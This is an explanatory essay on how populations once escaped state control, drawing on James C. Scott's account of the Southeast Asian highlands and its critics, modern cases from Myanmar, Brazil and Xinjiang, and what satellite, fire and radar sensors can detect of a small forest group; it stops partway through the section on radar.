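# Automated sensing and whether human populations can still hide

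## How did some peoples stay outside the control of states?

A refuge is a place or way of life in which a population stays outside the control of a stronger power, usually a state. Mountains, marshes, deserts and thick forests have all served as refuges, and the people who lived in them included runaway slaves and serfs as well as whole farming peoples who wanted to avoid taxes. Governments can now search land that no official has ever visited, using satellites, ground sensors and software that picks out signs of people in the data. Whether anyone can still hide from them depends partly on the sensors and partly on how the old refuges protected people, because a better sensor threatens a refuge only to the extent that its safety depended on not being seen.

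Much of the argument about those refuges starts from the work of James C. Scott, an American political scientist and anthropologist who taught at Yale. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes what officials must know about people before they can govern them. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) is about people who evaded officials and kept that knowledge from them. By Scott's account, most people lived outside states a thousand years ago, and at the end of the eighteenth century stateless peoples were a minority of humankind but still occupied most of the world's land.

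### What officials needed to know

Scott uses the word "legibility" for the degree to which an authority can count, locate, compare and record the people and resources it wants to govern. Villagers know who farms which strip and whose son is whose, but an official from the capital does not, and the local way of keeping track is little use to him.

Scott describes a Welshman who told a court his name was John ap Thomas ap William, or John, son of Thomas, son of William. His neighbours knew from this exactly which John he was. The court had never heard of Thomas or William, so it told him to take a permanent surname, and he got the name of his village. Once surnames were fixed and inherited, a clerk could follow a man, and later his children, from one list to the next.

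A census also gave ministers a count of people by place, from which they could work out how many taxpayers and recruits each district should supply. A land register, or cadastre, tied each plot to an owner, so a tax collector knew whom to bill and for how much. Standard measures made the entries comparable. Villagers might describe a field by the number of cows it could feed, which is useful to someone who keeps cows there, but a figure in hectares lets an official compare two fields without seeing either. Each of these devices discarded local detail. Most of the 1998 book is about the harm that followed when planners mistook the simplified record for the whole of reality, as in the forced villages of Tanzania in the 1970s. For the history of refuge, the record-keeping matters more than the planning.

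The records were also much worse than rulers wanted. Scott describes an early seventeenth-century order by King Thalun of Burma (now Myanmar) for a list of all cultivated land and of people's names, ages, sex, birthdays and children. Other decrees forbade subjects to move without permission, since every move made the list wrong. The king's own officials also had a reason to leave households off the royal rolls, because they could then tax those households themselves. When the crown ordered a new count of houses after a fire in Rangoon in 1810, officials left out 1,000 of the 2,500, so a family could go unrecorded even in the middle of a port city. The historian William Koenig, whom Scott cites, estimates that the crown lost between 10 and 40 per cent of its revenue to such practices.

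### Zomia and the friction of terrain

The historian Willem van Schendel proposed the name Zomia in 2002 for the highlands of Southeast Asia, taking it from words for "remote" and "people" in several related languages of the region. Scott uses it for nearly all the land above about 300 metres from the Central Highlands of Vietnam to northeastern India, including parts of Cambodia, Laos, Thailand, Burma and four provinces of China. About 100 million people from hundreds of ethnic groups live in this area of about 2.5 million square kilometres.

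Scott argues that many hill people descend from valley people who left, over some two thousand years, to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and war. People in the valleys have long regarded the hill peoples instead as living ancestors, left behind when everyone else took up irrigated rice and Buddhism. Specialists dispute how common such flight was, and Delalande notes in *Zomia, Land Without State*, a review of Scott's book, that few surviving testimonies document migration as flight.

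People could leave a state because land was plentiful. Southeast Asia had about 5.5 people per square kilometre in 1600, against roughly 35 in India and China. Rulers there were short of subjects, so they fought wars largely to bring back captives, whom they settled near the court. Thai and Burmese kings tattooed much of the male population to show whom each man served. Dissatisfied subjects could still leave, which Scott regards as the main check on what kings could demand.

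Friction of terrain, the extra time and effort needed to move officials, soldiers and grain across mountains, forest, swamp or long distances, protected people who had left a state. Grain set the tightest limit on a state's reach, because a team of oxen eats the equivalent of its cartload before it has covered 250 kilometres of flat ground. Scott reckons that a court's effective hold became tenuous beyond about 300 kilometres, even on level ground with good roads. Boats extended that reach a great deal. One calculation for thirteenth-century Europe puts the cost of shipping by sea at 5 per cent of the cost by land. Kingdoms therefore spread along rivers and stopped at the foot of the hills. The Burmese kingdom ruled from Ava and Mandalay included the river town of Magway but not the Shan Hills, which were closer to the courts.

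Scott illustrates the effect with a map of Mung Yang, a small town near the border between Burma and China, using a formula that adjusts walking speed for slope. A three-day journey from the town would take a day and a half or two days on flat land. Area grows with the square of distance, so halving the distance a soldier can march in a day, in every direction, reduces the land a ruler can control to a quarter. If control varies with ease of travel, a ruler at Mung Yang could hold less than a third of the land the same ruler could hold on a plain.

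Rain made the roads impassable from about May to October, and Scott suggests shrinking each kingdom on the map during those months to between a quarter and an eighth of its dry-season size. Burmese kings campaigned from November to February. If a punitive expedition destroyed a hill village's houses, the villagers could wait for the rains to cut the garrison's supply line.

People could avoid states at low altitudes as well as high ones. In the Andes the good grain land lies high up, so the states were in the mountains and the people who avoided them lived in the wet lowlands. Marshes protected people as well as hills did. The great marsh on the lower Euphrates sheltered people from state control for two thousand years, until Saddam Hussein's government drained it. Fugitives from slavery settled in the Great Dismal Swamp, on the border of Virginia and North Carolina.

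### Ways of living that were hard to govern

Scott argues that hill people stayed outside state control partly because of the terrain and partly because they deliberately lived in ways that made them hard to govern, even for officials who reached them.

The case is strongest for farming. Most hill farmers practised shifting cultivation (swidden, or slash-and-burn): they cleared and burned a patch of forest, planted a mixture of crops, and later moved to another patch. This yields less per hectare than irrigated rice but usually more per day of work, which matters more where land is abundant and labour is scarce. Lowland officials considered it primitive, but people had a reason to farm this way even where there was no tax collector. Whatever their reason, it made taxes harder to collect, because households were scattered, fields moved, and there was no single harvest for a collector to wait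 for.

Deliberate escape from states is easier to see in the Americas. Slaves who fled plantations founded maroon communities, one of which, Palmares in Brazil, had perhaps 20,000 inhabitants. Maroons picked sites with a single path in, which they could watch and block. They favoured cassava, yams and sweet potatoes, which are inconspicuous and can stay in the ground until needed. Scott also cites the Siriono of eastern Bolivia, who were village farmers until about 1920, when influenza and smallpox killed many of them. The survivors were too few to defend their crops against stronger neighbours and were in danger of enslavement, so they broke up into small foraging bands. Within a generation, the anthropologist Allan Holmberg mistook them for a remnant of the Stone Age, which suggests that foragers who seem ancient to an outsider may have given up farming recently.

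Ethnic identity in the hills was also fluid. Early colonial officials who tried to list the tribes found hamlets where several "peoples" lived side by side, individuals who spoke three or four languages, and groups that had changed their ethnic identity within a generation, so census categories soon went out of date. Many groups also had no permanent chief through whom a distant government could collect tax. Officials had to deal with each household separately, if they could find it.

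Scott's boldest claim, which he says is more speculative than his others, is that doing without writing was a more or less deliberate adaptation, because a group that keeps its genealogy in memory can revise it when alliances change. Virtually all hill peoples tell stories in which they once had writing and then lost it or had it stolen. These legends are suggestive, but because they describe loss or theft, they are poor evidence that anybody gave up writing by choice.

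Hill people still traded constantly with the valleys, where people wanted their forest products, and the royal courts knew they were there.

### A tax collector visits two villages

A simple calculation shows the difference that farming and terrain made. Suppose a royal tax collector has to visit two villages, each with 600 people and each 72 kilometres from the court by track. The villages are imaginary, but the speeds, loads and densities come from Scott.

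The first village grows irrigated rice in a valley. A man on foot covers about 24 kilometres a day over flat, dry ground, so the collector arrives on the third day. Low banks divide the fields into plots that a clerk can measure. The rice stands above ground and ripens at roughly the same time, so the collector can estimate the yield while it is growing and return with soldiers when it is ready. The farmers are unlikely to have left, because they have put years of labour into the channels and terraces. The collector loads each cart with 300 kilograms, the middle of Scott's range. If the oxen eat a full load in 250 kilometres, they eat 29 per cent of it, or 86 kilograms, on the 72-kilometre trip home. The remaining 214 kilograms reach the royal granary, where unhusked rice keeps well.

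The second village grows cassava and sweet potatoes on a hillside. Lieutenant C. Ainslie surveyed routes through the hills of eastern Burma for the British in January 1892. He averaged about 13 kilometres a day, and his slowest stage was barely 7. The collector needs five and a half days at Ainslie's average pace and more than ten at his slowest. Ainslie travelled in the dry season and noted that the route was impassable in the rains.

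The collector then has to find the taxpayers. Shifting cultivation seems to support at most 20 to 30 people per square kilometre, so 600 people are scattered in clearings across at least 20 square kilometres. Their crop is underground, so he cannot judge its size. There is no single harvest date, because the owners dig up what they need and leave the rest, and soldiers who want the crop have to dig it up too. Carts cannot use a footpath, so he hires porters, who carry 36 kilograms each under good conditions. It takes nine of them to replace one cart, and their load is worth less than the same weight of rice and spoils sooner.

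Both villages may produce the same amount of food, but the hill village adds almost nothing to what Scott calls the "state-accessible product", the part of a kingdom's total product that a ruler can assess, seize and carry home. If their harvests are equal, the hill farmer is better off, because the valley farmer gives up part of his grain and labour.

People who escaped taxation could still be attacked or enslaved. Destroying property was always easier than collecting taxes, so an expedition that could not tax a hillside could still burn its houses and any crops above ground. Root crops also gave no protection against slave raiders, who combed the hills every dry season. In the late nineteenth century, war captives made up three-quarters of the population of the kingdom of Chiang Mai, in what is now northern Thailand, and most slaves there seem to have come from hill peoples.

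### The limit at 1945

Scott warns in his preface that his argument is of little use for the years after 1945. By then or soon after, states had railways, all-weather roads, telephones, the telegraph, airpower, helicopters and, more recently, information technology, all of which made difficult terrain less of an obstacle. China's takeover of Tibet in 1951 shows what armies faced just before this equipment became widespread. Within six months the advance force in Lhasa was close to starving. Its rice went by ship to Calcutta and then over the mountains by mule. Bringing food from the north took 26,000 camels, more than half of which died or were injured on the way.

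Governments also came to want more from remote areas. They now claimed authority up to their borders, and land that had seemed useless turned out to hold oil, metals, timber and sites for dams. Several moved large numbers of lowland settlers into the hills. The change was slower in some places. The Pegu Yoma, a range of modest hills in the middle of Burma's rice plain, sheltered rebels until 1975.

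Of the technologies Scott lists, railways, roads and helicopters carry soldiers, settlers and supplies, and telephones and telegraphs carry orders. Only aircraft and information technology also help states observe people. On his account, then, the refuges of Zomia closed mainly because states became able to reach them and stay, but this leaves open how much observation contributed.

Control over a population requires all four of detection, identification, reach and motive. Detection is noticing that people, or traces of them, are present at a place. A trace is any physical sign that a sensor can record, such as smoke, a path or a clearing. Identification is establishing who those people are and what they are doing, which Scott's officials did with surnames and registers. Reach is the ability to act on people once they have been located. Motive is a reason to think the action worthwhile. The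 collector in the example had detected the hill village before he set out and knew roughly who lived there. He lacked reach for half the year and had little motive in the other half, though a slaver on the same path had enough motive. Satellites help with detection and, to some extent, identification. Reach and motive depend on transport, money and what the searcher wants.

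## Were refuges safe because they were unseen?

Valley courts knew that the hill peoples were there, so being unnoticed cannot explain why Zomia lasted as a refuge. A more plausible explanation is that officials could not learn enough about households and harvests in the hills to govern them. That explanation depends on hill people having been avoiding states, which several of Scott's critics doubt.

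### Did hill people flee from states?

Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma, made one of the most detailed criticisms of Scott's account in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010). He accepts much of it, including that the separation between hills and valleys grew in early modern times and that hill people shaped their societies partly in response to the kingdoms below. But he doubts that many of them had come from those kingdoms. The philosopher Daniel Little summarizes the argument in *Zomia reconsidered* (2010) and quotes Lieberman's view that, except perhaps in central Vietnam, there is only "a rather limited record of displacement and flight".

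Lieberman examined each of Scott's examples. Some concern people who fled China rather than a Southeast Asian kingdom. Some concern people who moved between hill districts, and others come from observers who reported a migration without mentioning hills. He found no Burmese-language sources in Scott's notes, and citations to only four of the more than 10,000 royal orders in a published ten-volume collection. Hill people's enemies were also not always states. Lieberman cites F. K. Lehman's work on the Chin of western Burma, who typically fought lowland bandits and independent local leaders but flattered themselves by calling these rivals agents of the Burmese king.

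In Scott's account, however, most hill people were evading the Chinese state. He considers the record clear enough after 1500, when Ming and Qing armies campaigned against hill peoples, and he points to the mid-nineteenth-century uprisings in southwestern China, which left millions seeking refuge. He also thinks flight from Burmese and Thai slave raiders is well documented. Lieberman sets the migrants from China aside because he is testing movement within Southeast Asia, so he and Scott disagree less about China than they first appear to. Lieberman cites a historical dictionary by the anthropologist Jean Michaud, which dates the substantial migrations of minority peoples from south China into the peninsula to between the 1860s and the 1890s. Those dates are still awkward for Scott because they fall late in the two thousand years his account is supposed to cover.

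Lieberman's comparison with Borneo weakens Scott's argument more than the gaps in the record do. Borneo's hill peoples practised shifting cultivation and spoke many local languages, much as people did in Zomia, but no predatory lowland kingdom surrounded them. If people live this way where there is no state to evade, steep land and a thin population may be enough to explain it. Scott therefore cannot infer from the farming that people meant to avoid taxes.

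Trade could make hill refuges safer or less safe. Scott argues that kings hunted for people because people were scarce. Lieberman replies that maritime commerce mattered as much to military success, and that Melaka, Aceh and other trading states grew powerful with small populations. A king with customs revenue had less reason to search the hills for subjects. *Zomia and beyond* (Michaud, 2010) describes caravans carrying hardwood, medicinal plants, silver and gemstones across the highlands, and gives particular attention to maize. Maize reached Asia from the Americas in the sixteenth century, grew on slopes without irrigation and stored well. It benefited highlanders, but it also allowed Han Chinese settlers to live in hills where only mountain groups had lived before. Michaud counts this settlement, together with taxation and state interference, as an important cause of conflict. Maize had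 therefore extended China's reach into the hills long before twentieth-century roads and helicopters.

The anthropologist Hjorleifur Jonsson objects to the concept of Zomia. He regards it as a metaphor that creates the opposition between free hills and oppressive valleys which Scott claims only to describe. Jonsson would rather study relations between town and countryside without treating either the state or the community as the driving force of history. The sociologist Tom Brass is harsher, and calls Scott's book a "history of nowhere". Delalande, who reports Brass's criticism, notes that local people seem never to have used the word Zomia, so they probably did not think of themselves as sharing a common resistance. This is evidence against a joint project among the hill peoples, but thousands of families could still have left the valleys separately. Brass also accuses Scott of playing into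 the hands of conservative neoliberals, but that has no bearing on whether states could tax people in the hills. Delalande defends the book by arguing that a thesis meant to unsettle confidence in the nation-state has to be clear and strong, and cannot always be nuanced.

Lieberman also corrects Scott on how far kings could reach. Burma's last dynasty drew large rice levies from Lower Burma, about 700 kilometres from its capitals and more than twice the radius Scott allows. Important campaigns also took place during the rains. The levies are weaker evidence about the hills than they seem, because boats could carry rice up the Irrawaddy but not up a mountain. All these objections concern why people lived in the hills and what kings could or would do about it, and neither Scott nor Lieberman thinks the hill peoples were hidden.

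### Harvests that a ruler could estimate

A ruler could know where a village was without knowing how much tax it could pay. *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman 2017) models this problem. In the model, a ruler who receives a poor harvest from a farmer does not know whether the season was bad or the farmer was idle. In another version, the farmer may have hidden some of the grain. The paper uses "transparency" to mean how well the ruler can tell, which is a narrow form of Scott's legibility.

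In the model, each plot gives either a high or a low harvest. The season is good with probability *p*, and the harvest is high only if the season is good and the farmer works hard. The ruler observes the harvest and a signal about the season, such as the height of a river flood. The signal is correct with probability *q*, so it is no better than a coin toss when *q* is 0.5 and always correct when *q* is 1. The ruler pays for the farmer's keep. To make him work, the ruler can pay a bonus after a high harvest and evict him after a low harvest if the signal indicated a good season.

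Eviction also costs the ruler, because he has to find and train a replacement. If the season was bad but the signal was good, he wrongly evicts a farmer who worked hard, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) each year. The threat of eviction lets him pay a smaller bonus, but when the signal is poor, with *q* below some threshold, wrongful evictions cost him more than he saves. He then never evicts anyone, and the farmer holds the land almost as if he owned it. Above the threshold, the ruler threatens eviction, cuts the bonus and keeps more of the crop.

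Mayshar and colleagues illustrate this with an average harvest of 1, good seasons in four years out of five, and an eviction cost of two average harvests. With these values, the formulas give a threshold of about 0.84 and the following division of the harvest.

| Chance that the signal is right | Ruler | Farmer | Lost through wrongful evictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 83 per cent | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
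| 90 per cent | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 100 per cent | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0 |

The farmer needs 0.60 to cover his subsistence and effort. A perfect signal therefore cuts his surplus from 0.10 to 0.03, although he works as hard and grows as much as before. The ruler's income rises by less than a quarter. Judging from these illustrative numbers, information can matter far more to the person being observed than to the treasury.

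The same reasoning applies to a king and his governors, since a governor can falsely report a bad year and keep the difference. In Egypt the Nile flooded the fields fairly evenly, and officials recorded its height as early as the third millennium BCE. Medieval Egyptian governments could predict their revenue from the flood gauge, and Mayshar and colleagues conjecture that the pharaohs did the same. Egyptian peasants did not own their land, and at least in the early Old Kingdom the king could dismiss his governors. In southern Mesopotamia the leading families of each city controlled the canals and knew how the farms were doing, which a distant king did not. Those families outlasted both Sargon's unified state, which lasted less than two centuries, and the later state ruled from Ur, which lasted one century. Farmers in northern Mesopotamia depended on patchy rain over uneven ground. Many owned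 their fields, and each central settlement controlled land only within about five kilometres.

These cases have a serious weakness as evidence that sight brings control. The model assumes that the government already has a monopoly on force and faces no rival, so it can reach its subjects from the start. In the historical examples, rulers could also get to the places they could see well. Inspectors measured the Nile's flood, but the river also carried them and the tax grain, and the deserts on either side made it hard for peasants to leave. In northern Mesopotamia grain had to travel overland, which Mayshar and colleagues themselves call another major reason why states there stayed small. They treat control of the canals in southern Mesopotamia as a form of transparency, but that control also includes the power to shut off a farmer's water.

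A study of eastern Congo by Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra, which Mayshar and colleagues cite, comes closer to separating the two. When the price of coltan rose, rival armed groups stopped fighting in the areas that produced it, and single groups established a monopoly of violence there. A rise in the price of gold had no such effect. Both price rises gave armed groups more reason to control the mines, but coltan ore is bulky and hard to conceal, while gold is easy to hide. Concealment made a difference here, but the miners were concealing their output from armed groups that knew where the miners were.

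### Myanmar's hills and the compounds at the border

Scott writes that only the modern state has the resources to bring places like Zomia under control. Myanmar's army has jets, helicopters and drones, yet it has failed to control much of the country's uplands since it seized power in February 2021. Kachin, Karen and other armed groups had already governed parts of the border hills for decades, and many of the army's new opponents went there to train with them. Fighters take cover from aircraft, but their organisations operate in the open, with headquarters, checkpoints, schools and spokesmen. The army has negotiated with many of their leaders.

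On 27 October 2023 three of these groups attacked together in northern Shan State. In August 2024 one of them, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army, completed its capture of Lashio, which housed one of the army's fourteen regional commands. The army could still bomb places it could not enter. In April 2023 its aircraft had killed more than 100 people in a single attack on the village of Pazigyi, in the Sagaing region. But the army could not collect taxes or staff police stations from the air, and its air force had no more success governing the hills than the Burmese expeditions that burned villages and went home before the rains.

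Myanmar's army got Lashio back in April 2025 through negotiation. China, which wanted quiet on its border and open trade routes, had closed crossings through which the armed groups got supplies and had pressed them to withdraw. Improved detection had little to do with the town's return, because the rebels' location had never been in doubt. The army also began to conscript men in 2024, and in 2025 it recaptured several other towns with more soldiers and more drones. Improved detection may have helped there, since the drones gave the army a better view of the battlefield.

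The scam compounds near Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, were even easier to see. They are walled estates where workers, many of them trafficked and held by force, defraud people over the internet. KK Park, one of the best known, grew from about 2020 beside the Moei River, which forms the border. Anyone on the Thai bank could photograph it. A Karen militia allied with Myanmar's army protected compounds in the area and profited from them. Much of the compounds' electricity came from Thailand.

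The Thai government could therefore have cut the supply without sending anyone across the river, but it waited until February 2025, about five years after building began, to stop electricity, fuel and internet connections to five border areas. A month earlier, criminals had lured a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, to Thailand and taken him across the border. Thailand had long had the information and the means to act, but the case gave it a stronger reason to, because it frightened Chinese tourists and increased the pressure from Beijing. Within weeks of the cut-off, militias released about 7,000 people.

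The compounds recovered quickly. In October 2025 the news agency AFP published satellite images of new construction at KK Park and of roofs covered with terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service that does not rely on Thai cables. Myanmar's army raided the site within days, and SpaceX, which owns Starlink, said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. The images may have hastened both decisions, although foreign governments were also pressing for action.

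### Gold mines mapped every month

The Yanomami Indigenous Territory, in the Brazilian Amazon on the border with Venezuela, offers a longer record. Gold miners work there illegally, and MAAP's *Illegal gold mining in Yanomami Indigenous Territory (northern Brazilian Amazon)* (2026) tracks them up to December 2025. MAAP is a monitoring programme of the conservation group Amazon Conservation, and a Brazilian organisation, Instituto Socioambiental, did the mapping. Its analysts examine satellite images by eye every month and outline bare soil, waste ponds and newly cleared forest. Since 2020 they have used images with a resolution of three metres. They compare the location of each clearing with those of villages, gardens, airstrips and health posts, because families also clear forest for gardens.

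Systematic monitoring began in 2018, and mining then grew faster than before. Miners damaged just over 1,000 hectares of new land in 2021 and nearly 1,800 in 2022. A new Brazilian government took office in January 2023, recognised a public health emergency among the Yanomami and began to remove the miners. New damage fell to 330 hectares in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 45 in 2025, about 97 per cent below the peak.

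MAAP attributes the fall directly to these operations, and the timing supports this. The price of gold more than doubled over the same three years, so the miners had not lost interest. Monitoring changed little after 2023. Analysts had already mapped the mines during the worst years of the invasion, but their maps did not help stop it until a government wanted to act on them.

The miners' behaviour since then suggests that being seen became riskier once officials were ready to respond. Analysts found 121 new patches in 2025, and nine in ten covered less than a hectare. Mining had spread out from its old centres around airstrips and moved closer to Venezuela, where miners can use airstrips beyond the reach of Brazilian inspectors. Small pits are easy to overlook, and Amazon Mining Watch, a separate monitoring system, found no new mining in the territory that year. Some miners may have dug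 small pits to escape notice, but others may have had fewer machines left after the raids, and the images don't show which. Some activity also moved into Venezuela, so the figures for the territory probably overstate the decline in mining across the region.

Local people notice things that the monthly maps leave out. A supply plane that lands on an existing strip clears no forest, so an analyst looking for bare soil will miss it. Yanomami and Ye'kwana communities have had an alert system since 2023 that lets monitors send coordinates with a photograph or a recorded description. The system logged 66 territorial alerts in 2025, of which 83 per cent concerned invasions, including the movement of aircraft, boats and barges. Others recorded attacks and the arrival of firearms.

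MAAP recommends continued satellite monitoring, but most of its proposals are for enforcement on the ground, including staffed posts and barriers on the rivers, regular patrols, inspections of fuel stations and joint action with Venezuela. Miners have also been adapting to the posts. Residents of one area have reported a quad-bike trail that would let supplies bypass the site of a new government base.

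### Sensors joined to police in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in northwestern China, surveillance and control increased together. From 2016 the regional government built thousands of small police posts, spaced a few hundred metres apart in city centres. It added checkpoints and cameras, collected DNA samples and iris scans, and sent officials to stay in villagers' homes. Police entered much of what they learned into a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate even unusual electricity use.

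In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as part of the *China Cables*. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government calls education and training and placed another 706 in criminal detention, confining about two-thirds of the people flagged. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. China's government rejects this and describes its policy as counter-terrorism and vocational training.

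Xinjiang's residents were never hidden, since most lived at registered addresses in towns and farming oases. The platform flagged people for police to suspect, whether or not the suspicion had any basis. Police posts were close enough for officers to act on a list within days, and the authorities had also recalled passports, which made it harder to leave. Cities in eastern China had dense camera networks too, but their governments did not intern people on this scale, so cameras alone cannot account for the internments.

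The government built up the sensors, the police force and the camps within a few years of one another, after deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014 hardened its policy. Nobody can say how many people it would have detained if the same police had used only paper files. The number could still have been very large, since the Soviet Union filled its camps without computers.

### Which condition was missing?

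Control requires detection, identification, reach and motive together, so it is more useful to ask which of them was missing while a refuge lasted. Giving each a percentage of the credit for the refuge's safety makes little sense.

States had detected the people in all the modern cases and, as far as anyone can tell, in most of Zomia, so a lack of detection explains very little about why those places stayed outside state control. Identification affected how much an authority could take from people and whom it could single out. A pharaoh with a flood gauge could take more from his farmers, and the police in Xinjiang could work through a list of names, but both already had the people within reach.

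The state's limited reach explains the most in Zomia and Myanmar, if we distinguish the ability to strike a place from the ability to stay there. Myanmar's army had every reason to retake the hills and could bomb them at will, but it didn't have enough soldiers and supplies on the ground. Motive best explains the delay on the Thai border, because Thailand could have cut off the electricity at any time.

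Motive and reach are harder to separate in Brazil, because whether agents have boats and posts depends on how much the government wants the miners gone. The same difficulty affects the argument between Scott and Lieberman. A king may have left a hill district alone because the climb was too hard or because he had enough revenue from trade, and his officials would have left few records in either case.

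These cases also share a bias, because somebody noticed all of them. A group that nobody detected would have paid no tax, suffered no raid and left no trace in a royal archive, so historians are bound to undercount refuges that worked by concealment. The maroons who planted inconspicuous crops evidently thought concealment was worth some trouble. It probably protected small bands of fugitives whose pursuers did not know where to look, but it could not have protected a hill people of many thousands who sold forest goods in the valley markets.

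## What can satellites, aircraft and ground sensors detect of a small group?

Maroons who hid in swamps had to evade pursuers on foot, but a group hiding today must also evade satellites that take photographs, measure heat or send out radar pulses, and drones that can search a single wood from just above the treetops. Few of these instruments can show a person. Most record traces that people leave, and a satellite that easily detects one kind of trace may miss another.

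To compare the sensors, suppose thirty people live in a rainforest, mostly by hunting and gathering. They have a garden 50 metres square and five thatched shelters, each 4 metres by 6. They cook over small fires and walk on paths half a metre wide, and they own no lamps, phones or radios.

### Why the sharpest images cover so little ground

The resolution of a satellite image is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller figure means a sharper image. Revisit time is the interval between opportunities to image the same place. The main optical satellites differ greatly in both.

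| Satellites | Resolution | Width of the strip photographed | Revisit time | Pixels in the group's garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 (US government) | 30 m | 185 km | 8 days | 3 |
| Sentinel-2 (European Union) | 10 m | 290 km | 5 days | 25 |
| Planet Labs' small satellites (commercial) | about 3 m | about 30 km each | about 1 day | 280 |
| Sharpest commercial satellites | about 0.3 m | 9 to 13 km | on request, up to several times a day | 28,000 |

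The strip narrows as the image gets sharper because a camera has a limited number of detectors to spread across the ground. A narrower strip also means a longer wait between images of the same place. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 14 times a day and passes over a new strip each time. If the strip is 290 kilometres wide, the satellite photographs about 4,100 of the 40,000 kilometres around the equator in a day and needs ten days to cover all of it. Two Sentinel-2 satellites cut that to five days. A satellite with a 13-kilometre strip would need about 200 days if it only looked straight down.

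Satellite operators get frequent images in two ways. Planet Labs, an American company, flies well over a hundred small satellites, so one passes over nearly every place each day. Operators of the sharpest satellites tilt them towards places that customers have asked for, which gives frequent views of an airbase or a port but leaves most of the world's forest unphotographed on any given day. Because somebody usually needs a reason to order a 30-centimetre image of a particular valley, these satellites are more useful for checking a place already under suspicion than for finding a group nobody suspects is there.

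Satellite images have become much sharper. The first American spy satellite images, in 1960, showed objects about 12 metres across, according to The New Atlantis' *The Open Sky*. Within a decade the figure was under 2 metres, and an image of Moscow from 1970 shows the queue outside Lenin's tomb. In 2014 the US government began letting companies sell images with a resolution of 25 centimetres. Its own satellites may resolve about 10 centimetres, an estimate based partly on an image President Trump posted in 2019.

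In satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, a person standing in the open covers only a few pixels and may be easier to notice by their shadow. A thatched shelter covers more than 250 pixels in these images, but fewer than three in Planet's daily images and less than one in Sentinel-2's. A garden large enough to cover three Landsat pixels shows up in all of these images and in Landsat's, but three pixels are too few to distinguish it from a gap left by a fallen tree.

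Cloud and leaves block the view of all these cameras. Cloud covers about 55 per cent of the world's land at any moment. If it came and went at random, a satellite that passed every five days would get a clear view about every eleven days. Rainforests are cloudier than average, so clear views there are less frequent. The forest canopy, the layer of branches and leaves at the top of the trees, is a worse obstacle because it stays in place. The garden is visible because the group cut the trees down. A sharper camera would not reveal shelters under closed canopy, because the leaves would still block its view.

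### Lamps and fires

The standard instrument for detecting lights at night is VIIRS, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite, which flies on American weather satellites. Its night-light band has a resolution of about 750 metres and covers the whole Earth every night, at around 1:30 a.m. local time. It can detect a single brightly lit fishing boat on a dark sea.

Many settlements are much dimmer than a fishing boat. In 2022, Ian McCallum and colleagues compared night-light data with maps of buildings and found no detectable light over 19 per cent of the world's settled area. Much of the unlit area was in rural Africa. These were ordinary villages, and a passing official could find most of them, so a dark pixel is poor evidence that nobody lives there. The imaginary group has no lamps, so VIIRS could record only its fires.

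VIIRS also has an infrared band for detecting fires, with a resolution of 375 metres. It can detect a fire far smaller than a pixel because, at the wavelength it uses, 3.7 micrometres, a square metre of fire at 527 °C emits about 3,000 times as much infrared as a square metre of soil at 27 °C.

We can use that ratio to estimate how much a fire would raise the apparent temperature of the pixel around it, assuming clear air and no trees overhead. If the group burned a patch 5 metres square to extend its garden, the fire would raise a VIIRS pixel's reading by about 10 °C, enough to be treated as a possible fire at night. A cooking fire of a quarter of a square metre would raise it by about 0.1 °C, which VIIRS couldn't distinguish from the ordinary differences between one patch of ground and the next.

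FireSat, a new group of satellites for spotting wildfires, has much smaller pixels. International Fire and Safety Journal's *FireSat satellite captures first wildfire images for global fire monitoring* gives a resolution of 50 metres and a strip 1,500 kilometres wide. In a 50-metre pixel, the same burning patch would add about 110 °C and the cooking fire about 6 °C. A 6 °C rise would be hard to notice on a sunny afternoon, when bare soil is far hotter than the grass beside it, but might stand out over cool, even ground at night. Muon Space (2026), which builds the satellites for the nonprofit Earth Fire Alliance, makes the more modest claim that they can detect fires as small as 5 metres by 5. A test satellite launched in March 2025 found a small roadside fire in Oregon that other satellites had missed.

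The first three operational FireSats reached orbit in July 2026 and should pass over every fire-prone region at least twice a day. According to HeliOps' *First EFA Operational FireSats Reach Orbit*, selected fire agencies and scientists were to get data in the last quarter of 2026, with global access by 2028 and hourly observations by 2029. *California Launches “FireSat” Wildfire-detection Satellites* (2026), from California's Wildfire Task Force, describes a full fleet of more than 50 satellites by 2030, with observations every 20 minutes.

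More frequent satellite passes would greatly improve the chance of one coinciding with a short fire. If the group keeps a fire going for three hours a day, two passes a day at random times would coincide with it about once every four days, while passes every 20 minutes would do so every day. The satellite would still need a strong enough signal, and a closed canopy absorbs most of the infrared from a small fire beneath it. Infrared passes through smoke and thin cloud but not thick rain cloud, although Muon Space says its instrument sees through smoke and clouds.

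### Radar that passes through cloud and leaves

A radar satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. It combines echoes from many points along its orbit, as if it had an antenna several kilometres long, called a synthetic aperture. Without this technique, the images would be far too blurred to show a village.

Radar pulses with longer wavelengths get deeper into a forest, because waves pass fairly easily around objects much smaller than their wavelength. The sharpest commercial radars use waves about 3 centimetres long, which bounce off leaves and twigs near the treetops. Waves of 24 centimetres pass most leaves and bounce off branches and trunks. At about 70 centimetres, a good part of the signal reaches the trunks and the ground.

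NISAR, a joint American and Indian satellite launched in July 2025, uses the 24-centimetre wavelength worldwide. NASA's *NISAR Mission Overview* gives a resolution of 3 to 10 metres, depending on the mode, and a strip 240 kilometres wide. The satellite repeats its track every 12 days and images each place from two directions in that time, so images average six days apart. The public has been able to download calibrated data since 20 July 2026, according to NASA Earthdata's *NISAR L-Band Data Released, Expanding Record of Surface Changes* (2026).

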